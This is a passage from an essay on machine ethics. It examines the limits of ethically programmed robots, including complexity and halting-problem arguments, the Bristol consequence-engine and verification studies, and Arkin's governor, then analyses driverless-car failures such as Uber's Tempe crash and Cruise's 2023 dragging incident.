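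He also considers two measures that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. One lets a human override the ethical component after entering credentials, so that investigators can later identify who did it. The other is a "guilt" counter that rises when the robot learns it has acted unethically and makes it more cautious from then on. Neither measure gives the robot the missing fact. The counter takes effect only after the first tower has fallen, but it may still be useful when nobody has found the cause of the error.

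These cases are imagined, so they do not show how often real robots would fail in this way, but one coherent case is enough to show that a perfect ethical reasoner can still act wrongly on wrong inputs. Briggs's further claim, that ethical robots need to infer people's beliefs and intentions, applies only to some machines. LADYBIRD, for example, takes no instructions about which insects are ladybirds, so nobody can lie to it about them. Briggs wrote that nothing in principle prevents a solution to these difficulties, though it may lie far in the future.

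### Is the best action too hard to compute?

Some authors argue that there are obstacles in principle. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, surveys what computational complexity theory implies for machines that follow various moral theories, including those that judge actions by their outcomes. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

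A care robot might have 30 optional tasks for the evening. Opening the window may be good for the patient, and so may a bath, but doing both could give the patient a chill. Since the tasks interact, the robot cannot score them one by one and add up the results. It would have to compare all 2^30 (1,073,741,824) combinations, including doing nothing.

Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Someone who judges one salad per second would need about 34 years to find the best one, while a computer that evaluates a billion combinations per second would need about one second. But every extra factor doubles the work, so the same computer would need 13 days for 50 factors and about 36.5 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is roughly the time at one combination per second.) The numbers grow even faster if the order of the tasks matters. Ten tasks can form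 1,023 sets of one or more, but 9,864,100 sequences.

Uncertainty makes the problem harder. In a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of events depend on each other, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in general, so most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every network. Even approximating these probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general. For an agent that observes only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future, finding the optimal policy is undecidable, which means no algorithm can do it in every case.

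Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His results justify this if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best option in every case within a reasonable time. They do not rule out a machine that chooses well enough. Stenseke recommends that developers aim for the best possible result with limited resources. He also notes that small inputs remain manageable and that the results may have limited relevance to many real systems, such as self-driving cars.

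A problem's structure can make it far easier to solve. Suppose the care robot's 30 tasks fall into ten groups of three, and tasks interact only within their own group. Each group has 2^3 = 8 combinations, so the robot needs to evaluate only 80. The best combinations from each group together form the best plan for the whole evening. If the robot needs only a safe plan, and all the dangers come from pairs of tasks, it can check a proposed plan against a list of at most 435 pairs.

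Settling for an adequate choice requires someone to decide how far from the best is acceptable, and Stenseke points out that the answer may vary greatly from case to case. Forgetting an insulin injection is a much larger shortfall than forgetting to plump a pillow. Finding any plan that meets a long list of arbitrary conditions can also be NP-hard.

The shortcuts depend on knowing which tasks interact. If a patient starts taking a drug that makes hot baths dangerous, but the model puts medicines and baths in separate groups, the robot will evaluate all 80 combinations correctly and still choose a harmful one.

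### Passamonti's halting-problem argument

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, bases a stronger conclusion on a theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936. The theorem states that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, that runs H on D itself. D would then run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

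Passamonti applies this to explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense, that infer their moral principles from data. He reduces their moral decisions to the question of whether an action has a certain moral property, such as being permissible, while remaining consistent with the machine's existing commitments. His example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone decides to strike an airbase, but civilians gather near the target before the strike, and it has to consider the question again.

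If the new calculation never ends, the drone carries on with the strike by default, without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will always reach a decision. He argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that the drone is not one.

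Turing's theorem does not support this conclusion, because it rules out a single checker that works for all programs, and the engineers need to check only the drone's program. Engineers can often prove easily that a particular program stops. For example, a program that scores 100 options once each and picks the highest must stop after the hundredth. A standard image-recognition network also performs a fixed number of operations on each picture, even if nobody understands the values it has learned. Passamonti's conclusion that people cannot know whether such a machine will reach a decision therefore does not follow from their inability to understand what it has learned.

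Engineers can also guarantee an outcome for programs that might otherwise run forever. They could give the drone's calculation half a second and add a timer that aborts the strike if there is no answer by then. As long as the timer works, the drone will always either finish the calculation or abort the strike. Anyone can determine whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. Passamonti requires moral agents to decide "within the required time constraints", and a decision that arrives a week late is as useless to the civilians as one that never arrives. The drone in his example strikes by default because its designers chose that default. Turing's theorem does not require it.

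Passamonti could reply that a drone that aborts when its time runs out has not made a moral judgement about the civilians. That is a reasonable objection to calling the drone a moral agent, but it no longer depends on the halting problem. People may not always meet his standard either. He writes that a human operator would always decide, but he gives no argument for this, and people sometimes freeze in emergencies.

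A timer guarantees that a robot will act, but not that it will have considered the right facts. When a timer ran out, R2D1 could have carried out the best plan it had found so far. But if it had not yet considered what else was on the wagon, it would have pulled out the battery and the bomb together, as R1 did.

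## What have experiments with ethically programmed robots shown?

Dennett's and Briggs's robots are imaginary, and few researchers have put ethical rules into real ones. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give physical robots even limited moral principles, one by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson and the other by the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol. Most other work was theoretical or used simulations.

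*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the Bristol experiments, in which a small wheeled robot tries to stop other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole.

### How the consequence engine works

A consequence engine is a component that simulates the outcome of each possible action and rules out or ranks actions by predicted harm. In the Bristol robot, named A after Asimov, it runs alongside the ordinary controller and repeats these steps every half second.

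The engine first loads the current positions and headings of A and the other robots into a simulator. For each of about 30 possible actions by A, it then simulates what all the robots will do over the next ten seconds. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can test all the actions in about half a second. An evaluator scores the danger to each robot in each outcome, and a short rule uses the scores to weight the actions. A's controller then selects an action.

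Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot and a human both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the human. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, because a bump is less dangerous for her than a fall.

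If the simulator does not contain the hole, the human's scores become 0, 0, 4 and 0. The same rule then excludes the collision, which is the only action that would save her.

### One robot in danger, then two

The experiment took place in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. The researchers gave robot A the hole's location, so it did not have to find the hole itself, and a motion-tracking system supplied the positions of the other robots. Robot H, which played the human, could avoid collisions but had no information about the hole.

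When A was alone, it avoided the hole on every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and cut across H's path. This triggered H's collision avoidance and turned it away every time, and A then continued to its goal.

The researchers then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

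Winfield found the reason for the 14 failures by watching the videos. A would set off towards one robot, detect that the other was also in danger and change course, leaving too little time to reach either. The engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its last choice, so A was not committed to the rescue it had begun. The successes depended on chance, because small differences in when and where the robots started sometimes made one of them appear endangered first.

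A's model contained the hole and both robots, so missing information did not cause these failures. A tie-breaking rule would probably have prevented many of them. The researchers deliberately left one out, partly because they thought ethicists should decide whom a robot saves. That is a good reason not to rank one person above another, but a robot doesn't need such a ranking to finish a rescue it has already started.

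Winfield and colleagues state several limits. They programmed the model of the arena in advance, so A could not respond to changes in it. A also assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. H deviated slightly, but the half-second updates corrected the error as A came closer.

The experiment also simplified the harms. In the illustration, a collision scores 4, but the version on the real robots added no penalty for coming too close to another robot, because they already used infrared sensors to avoid collisions. This was reasonable for small robots that turn away from each other, but a frail person might not turn away in time and could be hurt by the rescue.

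In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield answers the title's question with "not very", although he considers the robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. He also quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that it could choose the right action all things considered.

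### What the formal proof covers

Thirty-three runs show only what happened in those runs. Model checking, a formal verification method, examines every possible execution of a program or model and determines whether a stated property holds in all of them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied it to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

The method needs a finite number of states, which a real arena does not have. The researchers therefore rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

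They proved that the robot always reached its target, but could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove, for each human, that if the robot registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never later registered that human as having fallen. A separate probability calculation showed that the first human never fell in and the second fell in 71.875% of the time.

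The robot always saved at least one human on the grid, but in the arena it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid. The robot could reach any square in one step, so it lost no time by changing its decision, whereas that lost time had caused the failures in the arena.

The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, and each could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot has a collision. That makes 2^16, or 65,536, possible sets of predictions. Let S(a) mean that the engine selects action a, and F(a) that it predicts the human will fall if the robot does a. One of the properties they proved is:

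□[(S(a₁) ∧ F(a₁)) → (F(a₂) ∧ F(a₃) ∧ F(a₄))]

The box means "always". If the engine selects an action that it predicts will let the human fall, it also predicts a fall for every other action. This result is more general than the grid results because it holds wherever the predictions come from.

However, F(a) is a prediction and can be wrong. Suppose the floor has a second hole that is missing from the simulator, and a₁ sends the human into it. Then F(a₁) is false, so the formula doesn't restrict choosing a₁. If the robot chooses it, the human falls even though the proof is correct. A model checker can try every combination of the outcomes it is given, but it cannot account for a hole that those outcomes leave out.

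Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on its simulator and evaluates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when an action will later leave only bad options. It rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, which is too simple for a home robot that has to weigh privacy against reporting a problem. People must also set its ethical priorities in advance.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later moved the verified reasoning onto real robots in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They added a planner that proposes new actions when all the existing ones would leave a human in danger. If the human is walking towards a dangerous object, the planner suggests three points on the path where the robot could intercept them. The system ranks the options by Asimov's laws, which the researchers chose as a familiar test case and do not recommend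 as a code of ethics.

This system assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and will avoid colliding with the robot. It takes the object nearest to the line of travel as the goal. A person pacing during a phone call would break the first assumption, and the robot might intercept them for no reason or fail to intercept them. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. They claim instead that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

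### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots uses rules about what is permitted. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine.

The governor is a separate module that intercepts any proposed action involving lethal force. It collects information about the situation, converts it into logical statements, and compares these with prohibitions and obligations based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor blocks it. Otherwise, it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target while keeping collateral damage as low as possible.

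Suppose the rules prohibit firing on an ambulance. The governor applies that prohibition only if the logical statements describe the vehicle as an ambulance. If they wrongly describe it as a troop carrier, the prohibition does not block the strike. Briggs's point about wrong inputs applies here too, but in this case an error could kill the people in the ambulance.

Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin's team called accurate identification of targets, with measures of uncertainty, a major assumption of its research. The team's case studies supplied the relevant information as part of each scenario, so they could test whether the governor applied its rules correctly, but not whether a robot in combat would have the right facts to apply them to.

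Another weakness of a veto is that a governor given only harmful proposals can block them all but cannot generate a better one. The Bristol robot could leave its own task to rescue H because its list of possible actions covered the area around the hole.

A later version of the governor monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients can lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may miss or misread how they feel. The system looks for signs such as raised voices and responds with a remark or gesture. A raised voice is easier to detect than a combatant, but it is ambiguous because the caregiver may be angry or the patient may be hard of hearing.

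### Ethical choice in "unforeseen" emergencies

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied what an unmanned civilian aircraft should do when none of its normal plans work. Their program, Ethan, first tries its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are already ethical. If none of them works, Ethan requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Ethan then uses a ranking of those concerns to choose the least bad plan.

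In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and to the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right risks damage to the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (rank 3). Going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft (rank 4). Ethan compares the most serious concern that each plan violates and turns left, because that plan violates nothing above rank 2.

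When options tie on their worst ethical concern, the program compares their other concerns. In another scenario, an aircraft is running out of fuel and must land on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people. Landing in the field with people involves a possible violation of rank 5, the most serious of the three options. The road and the power lines both involve a possible violation of rank 4, but the power lines also involve one of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

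The ranking considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not how likely or extensive the harm is. A 1% risk of brushing someone's sleeve and a 90% risk of killing them would violate the same concern. The researchers chose this approach, which keeps the comparison simple enough to verify.

In a third scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and does not take the expected evasive action. A model checker explored every order in which Ethan's plans might fail, which took 54 model states and less than half a minute per property. It verified that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious.

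The researchers had foreseen all of these emergencies. They developed the scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, and wrote the planner's answers to each by hand. "Unforeseen" here means that the aircraft's normal plans do not cover the situation. If a mechanic were kneeling behind the runway lights, Ethan would turn towards the mechanic and the proof would still hold, because the label on "turn left" would list only the aircraft and the lights.

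Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer knows every context the aircraft can enter, and describe unknown contexts as a harder problem for later work. They suggest that each context could have its own software agent, which would inform an arriving aircraft of what counts as harm there. This would help an aircraft at an unfamiliar airport, but whoever wrote the airport's agent would still have to anticipate the mechanic.

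### Planning with uncertain outcomes and rival moral theories

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) address the probabilities of different outcomes and disagreement about which moral theory is right, both of which Ethan leaves out. They tested their method in software, without a robot.

The method uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that judges a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. For example, a company might have to choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it will have no reason to regret its choice, because the risk was justified.

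To turn this into a calculation, the planner compares policies, meaning complete plans for what to do in each state at each time. An outcome of one policy is regrettable under a moral theory if it passes two tests. Another policy must have a possible outcome that the theory considers better, and that other policy must also have had better prospects according to the theory when the choice was made. The second test prevents the planner from condemning a good decision merely because it turned out badly. For each policy π, the planner adds up the probabilities of regret over all the theories:

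N(π) = Σₘ P(π leads to an outcome that is regrettable under theory m)

The policy with the lowest total is chosen. Users can also rank the theories, and a theory that favours a policy then blocks objections from lower-ranked theories.

The test case is a well-known dilemma in which Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. A delivery will arrive in 200 minutes, which the planner divides into 20 steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step and Carla has a 10% chance. Hal also has a 20% chance of being arrested if he goes to her house.

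When the planner ranks Hal's and Carla's welfare equally, it recommends stealing the insulin, with a regret score of 0.109. If it ranks Carla's welfare first, Hal must wait at home. Adding an absolute rule against theft raises the score for stealing to 0.237, but the planner still recommends it. If the rule instead allows theft with compensation, Hal leaves Carla the larger of two possible sums, and the score is 0.147.

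These scores follow from the scenario's probabilities. To take the insulin, Hal has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then spends 18 steps without insulin and has a 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, chance of dying. The probability of both is 0.109. The rule against theft adds the full 0.128, for a total of 0.237. The larger payment fails to cover the cost 30% of the time, so the compensation rule adds only 0.038.

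Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from cases in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but this arithmetic points to Carla's death. By the same arithmetic, the recommended theft raises Hal's chance of survival from almost zero to about 13% and gives Carla about an 11% chance of dying. The planner makes this trade explicit, and people could reasonably reject it.

The planner's probabilities cover only the outcomes and actions in its model. Hal can wait, go to Carla's house, search, pay, steal or leave. Most people would try both phoning Carla to ask and calling an ambulance before breaking in, but the planner cannot recommend either under any ranking of moral theories, because neither action is in its model.

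Each calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory requirements to grow exponentially, and recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Who chose the morally relevant variables?

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Who chose the variables |
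|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues, arena | Number of robots in danger, small differences at the start | Location of the hole, what counted as danger | The researchers |
| Dennis and colleagues, formal proof | Humans' moves, predicted outcomes | Four kinds of outcome and their priority | The researchers |
| Arkin's governor | Military scenario | Legal constraints, facts supplied with each scenario | The researchers, drawing on military law |
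| Dennis and colleagues, aircraft | Emergency, which plans failed | Ranked concerns, labels on the plans | The researchers, after consulting two aviation experts |
| Kolker and colleagues, insulin | Moral theories and their ranking | Possible actions and outcomes, probabilities | The researchers, adapting a published dilemma |

The Andersons' system, GenEth, gave ethicists a larger role. According to Dennis and Fisher's survey, it learns a principle for choosing between actions from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. In one application, a simulated care robot used such a principle to choose among six actions, including reminding a patient to take medicine and recharging itself. The robot compared the actions on eight features, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Learning from experts can improve how a robot weighs these features, but the robot still needs correct information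 about each of them.

Kolker and colleagues would leave the choice of moral theories to stakeholders, such as a system's owners, its regulators and the people it affects. More people would probably notice more omissions, and someone with diabetes might well have mentioned the ambulance. But Dennis and Fisher argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) that collecting stakeholders' values does not guarantee that a system is correct. Stakeholders face the qualification problem too, because they can name only the considerations that occur to them.

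The researchers could test the effect of an omission directly in the Bristol arena by adding a second virtual hole, leaving it out of A's model and counting how often A steers H into it. They would have to record falls into both holes, because a score based on A's own model would count some falls into the second hole as rescues.

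## Does restricting where a robot works solve the problem?

The Bristol robot's environment model fitted its arena well because the researchers had built the arena themselves. Makers of other robots can similarly change a robot's surroundings to suit its model, or keep the robot away from places that the model does not fit.

Tamburrini breaks this strategy into two steps. Engineers first describe an idealised world in which the robot behaves as they want, then change the real surroundings to resemble that world as closely as possible.

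The first step relies on a result in mathematical logic. If a set of statements contains no contradiction, then some collection of objects and relations makes them all true. An engineer who writes "every object on the belt is a gearbox" and "nothing else in the room moves" has therefore described a possible world, and a robot arm in that world would never hit anyone. But the result doesn't guarantee that anyone can build such a world, or that the robot would be useful in it.

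Restricting where a robot works comes close to solving the problem in factories. Human workers are a major source of disturbances there, so companies often keep robots and workers in separate areas. A welding arm that has no model of people can work safely behind a fence if opening the gate cuts its power. Somebody still has to check that the fence is intact and the switch works, but that is much less to account for than everything a person might do near the arm.

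The robot must also still be able to do its task in the altered surroundings. A welding arm can work behind a fence because gearboxes can still reach it, but a care robot cannot be fenced off from the patient it has to lift.

### Envelopment and its costs

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of adaptation envelopment. In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. A dishwasher is a household example. A robot that washed plates at a sink would be very hard to build, so manufacturers put a simple machine inside a box that suits it. Floridi warns that people may adapt their surroundings and habits to what their machines can handle.

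The philosopher Scott Robbins applies envelopment to machine-learning systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. He argues that people can use such a system responsibly if they know its training data, its possible inputs and outputs, its function and its boundaries. That requirement is practical for a program that reads scans from one model of scanner, but a delivery robot's inputs include anything that might appear on a pavement, so specifying the limits of those inputs runs into the qualification problem again.

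Envelopment can also burden people who gain nothing from the robot. A factory owner pays for the fence and profits from the welding arm, but on a public street, the people who have to adapt to the robot may not be the ones who benefit from it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Atlanta. The school district then urged its bus drivers to take extra care whenever they saw a Waymo near a stop. The drivers had to do extra work because of a service they neither owned nor used.

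The same issue arises on a smaller scale in homes. A care home resident may be glad to get rid of a rug she could trip over, but less glad to be told where her armchair has to stand. She has more reason to accept the change if the robot helps her than if it mainly saves the home money.

Cities could reserve whole roads for automated vehicles. Goodall (2014) points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that even these roads would have debris, wildlife and bad weather. In the United States, wildlife was involved in 256,000 crashes in 2000.

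### What an operational design domain leaves open

Companies that run driverless cars mostly choose suitable streets rather than rebuild unsuitable ones. They state an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. Under a 2016 US federal policy, this should cover road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such domain in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber was testing cars in Tempe, Arizona, on routes it had mapped in detail. It limited the cars to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain, heavy snow and snow-covered roads, but allowed driving at night. The software would engage only on a mapped route, but the person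 in the driver's seat was responsible for following the weather limits.

Each of these conditions limits one specified factor and leaves everything else unrestricted. Two situations can have the same road, speed and weather when only one has a mattress in the lane. One of Uber's test cars hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a cycle lane into its path, and no limit on speed or weather would have excluded that bollard.

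Waymo's service has produced similar cases. In December 2025, its cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco when a power failure put out the traffic lights (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). Waymo has since recalled software twice over road conditions, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. One recall concerned cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The other concerned driving at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

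Once an operator knows about these, it can add them to its list of exclusions. But floods and power failures can begin while a car is carrying a passenger. The car is then outside its domain even if it hasn't moved, and it needs a fallback.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working as its maker intended. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to shrink the two hazardous groups. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the design or by excluding the hazard from the domain. They test widely, in simulation and on the road, to find unknown hazards.

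A method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good can estimate how often new kinds of hazard will appear, even though nobody can count how many remain unknown. Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 trips, and 30 kinds of hazard occurred exactly once in them. The chance that the next trip brings a new kind is then roughly 30/10,000, or 0.3%. The estimate assumes that future trips resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how severe the new hazard will be.

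Testing also achieves little if the company doesn't act on what it already knows, as happened in Tempe.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 45 mph. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the car was inside its operational design domain in every stated respect. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her soon afterwards. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software processed these signals.

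| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
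| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. So although the sensors tracked Herzberg across the road, the software repeatedly disregarded the positions that showed she was crossing.

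The software had a category for pedestrians, and it could predict that one would cross away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, since the design did not account for jaywalking.

The lost information would have been enough to save her. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and moving at 20 m/s. Uber let the software brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software had predicted at that point that she would keep walking, it could have stopped the car with about 0.4 seconds to spare for delays.

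Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg within its limits. Uber had also programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software was meant to check the hazard during that second while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator until the second had passed. It then sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died.

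The software had finally predicted the collision, but Uber's rules stopped it from braking hard. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber and Volvo, the car's maker, considered incompatible with Uber's system. Neither decision was a gap in the environment model. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory braking active and ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

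The operator was the remaining safeguard. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and looked down towards it for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

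Jaywalking was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448, and Uber could have planned for it. The company later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. It is less clear that anyone had foreseen that the software would repeatedly change its classification of a person pushing a bicycle, erasing its record of her movement each time.

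Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by jaywalking, and tests found methamphetamine in her blood. Goodall argues that an automated vehicle should protect even people who are at fault, and that avoiding liability is not the same as acting ethically. If a company says that its domain assumes lawful pedestrians, as Uber might have, it should have to keep jaywalkers off the road before relying on that assumption.

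### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the consultancy Exponent into the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

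The woman stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her, and crossed the taxi's lane first. The software predicted that she would clear its path in time, so the taxi kept accelerating. She stopped in the Nissan's lane 4.7 seconds before the taxi hit her, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

By then the software had predicted paths for her and for the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's route, and did not account for what a crash between them might do. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and carried her on its bonnet and roof.

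Within a second, the taxi was tracking her only intermittently. She fell into its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 metres ahead. The taxi could still have avoided her completely by braking at that moment. It began to brake and steer only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to something its software had detected in the road ahead. It hit her at 18.6 mph and a front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.

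The software then had to determine from its last tracking data where the taxi had been hit. The woman was so close that the taxi's lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software registered a side collision. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after a side collision and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat this as a place to stop.

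The taxi moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made one wheel slip. The software treated the difference in wheel rotation as a sign of degraded performance and halted the taxi 8.8 seconds after the first impact. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

Two gaps contributed to her injuries. Before the impact, the software was tracking two other road users but did not represent a relation between them. Afterwards, it did represent where the collision had occurred, but the location was wrong and the software acted on it without checking. Koopman argues that the taxi should have stayed put at least until a person at Cruise's remote assistance centre had overridden the stop. In his account, some Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect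 the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash. But deciding that a car should stay still after hitting something it can't locate doesn't require predicting this exact accident.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman describes the problem as one of "functional insufficiencies", the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

Exponent estimated that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The taxi had 2.9 seconds after the Nissan hit the woman, less than the minimum total of 3.1, so an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman objects to judging the taxi's collision with her by human reaction times when the industry promotes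 its cars as reacting faster than people.

The Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the first collision, and the map error was a mistake in the data. Cruise's conduct afterwards was a separate failure. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, yet its representatives did not mention it. They relied on a video, which poor internet connections interrupted in several meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to mislead. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

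This silence matters to any policy that restricts where robots work, even though it did not injure the woman. Regulators can adjust a domain only if they learn what went wrong inside it. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

### Waymo and the school buses

Designers of driverless cars for American streets know about school buses. Drivers in Texas must stop and wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars have driven past such buses many times.

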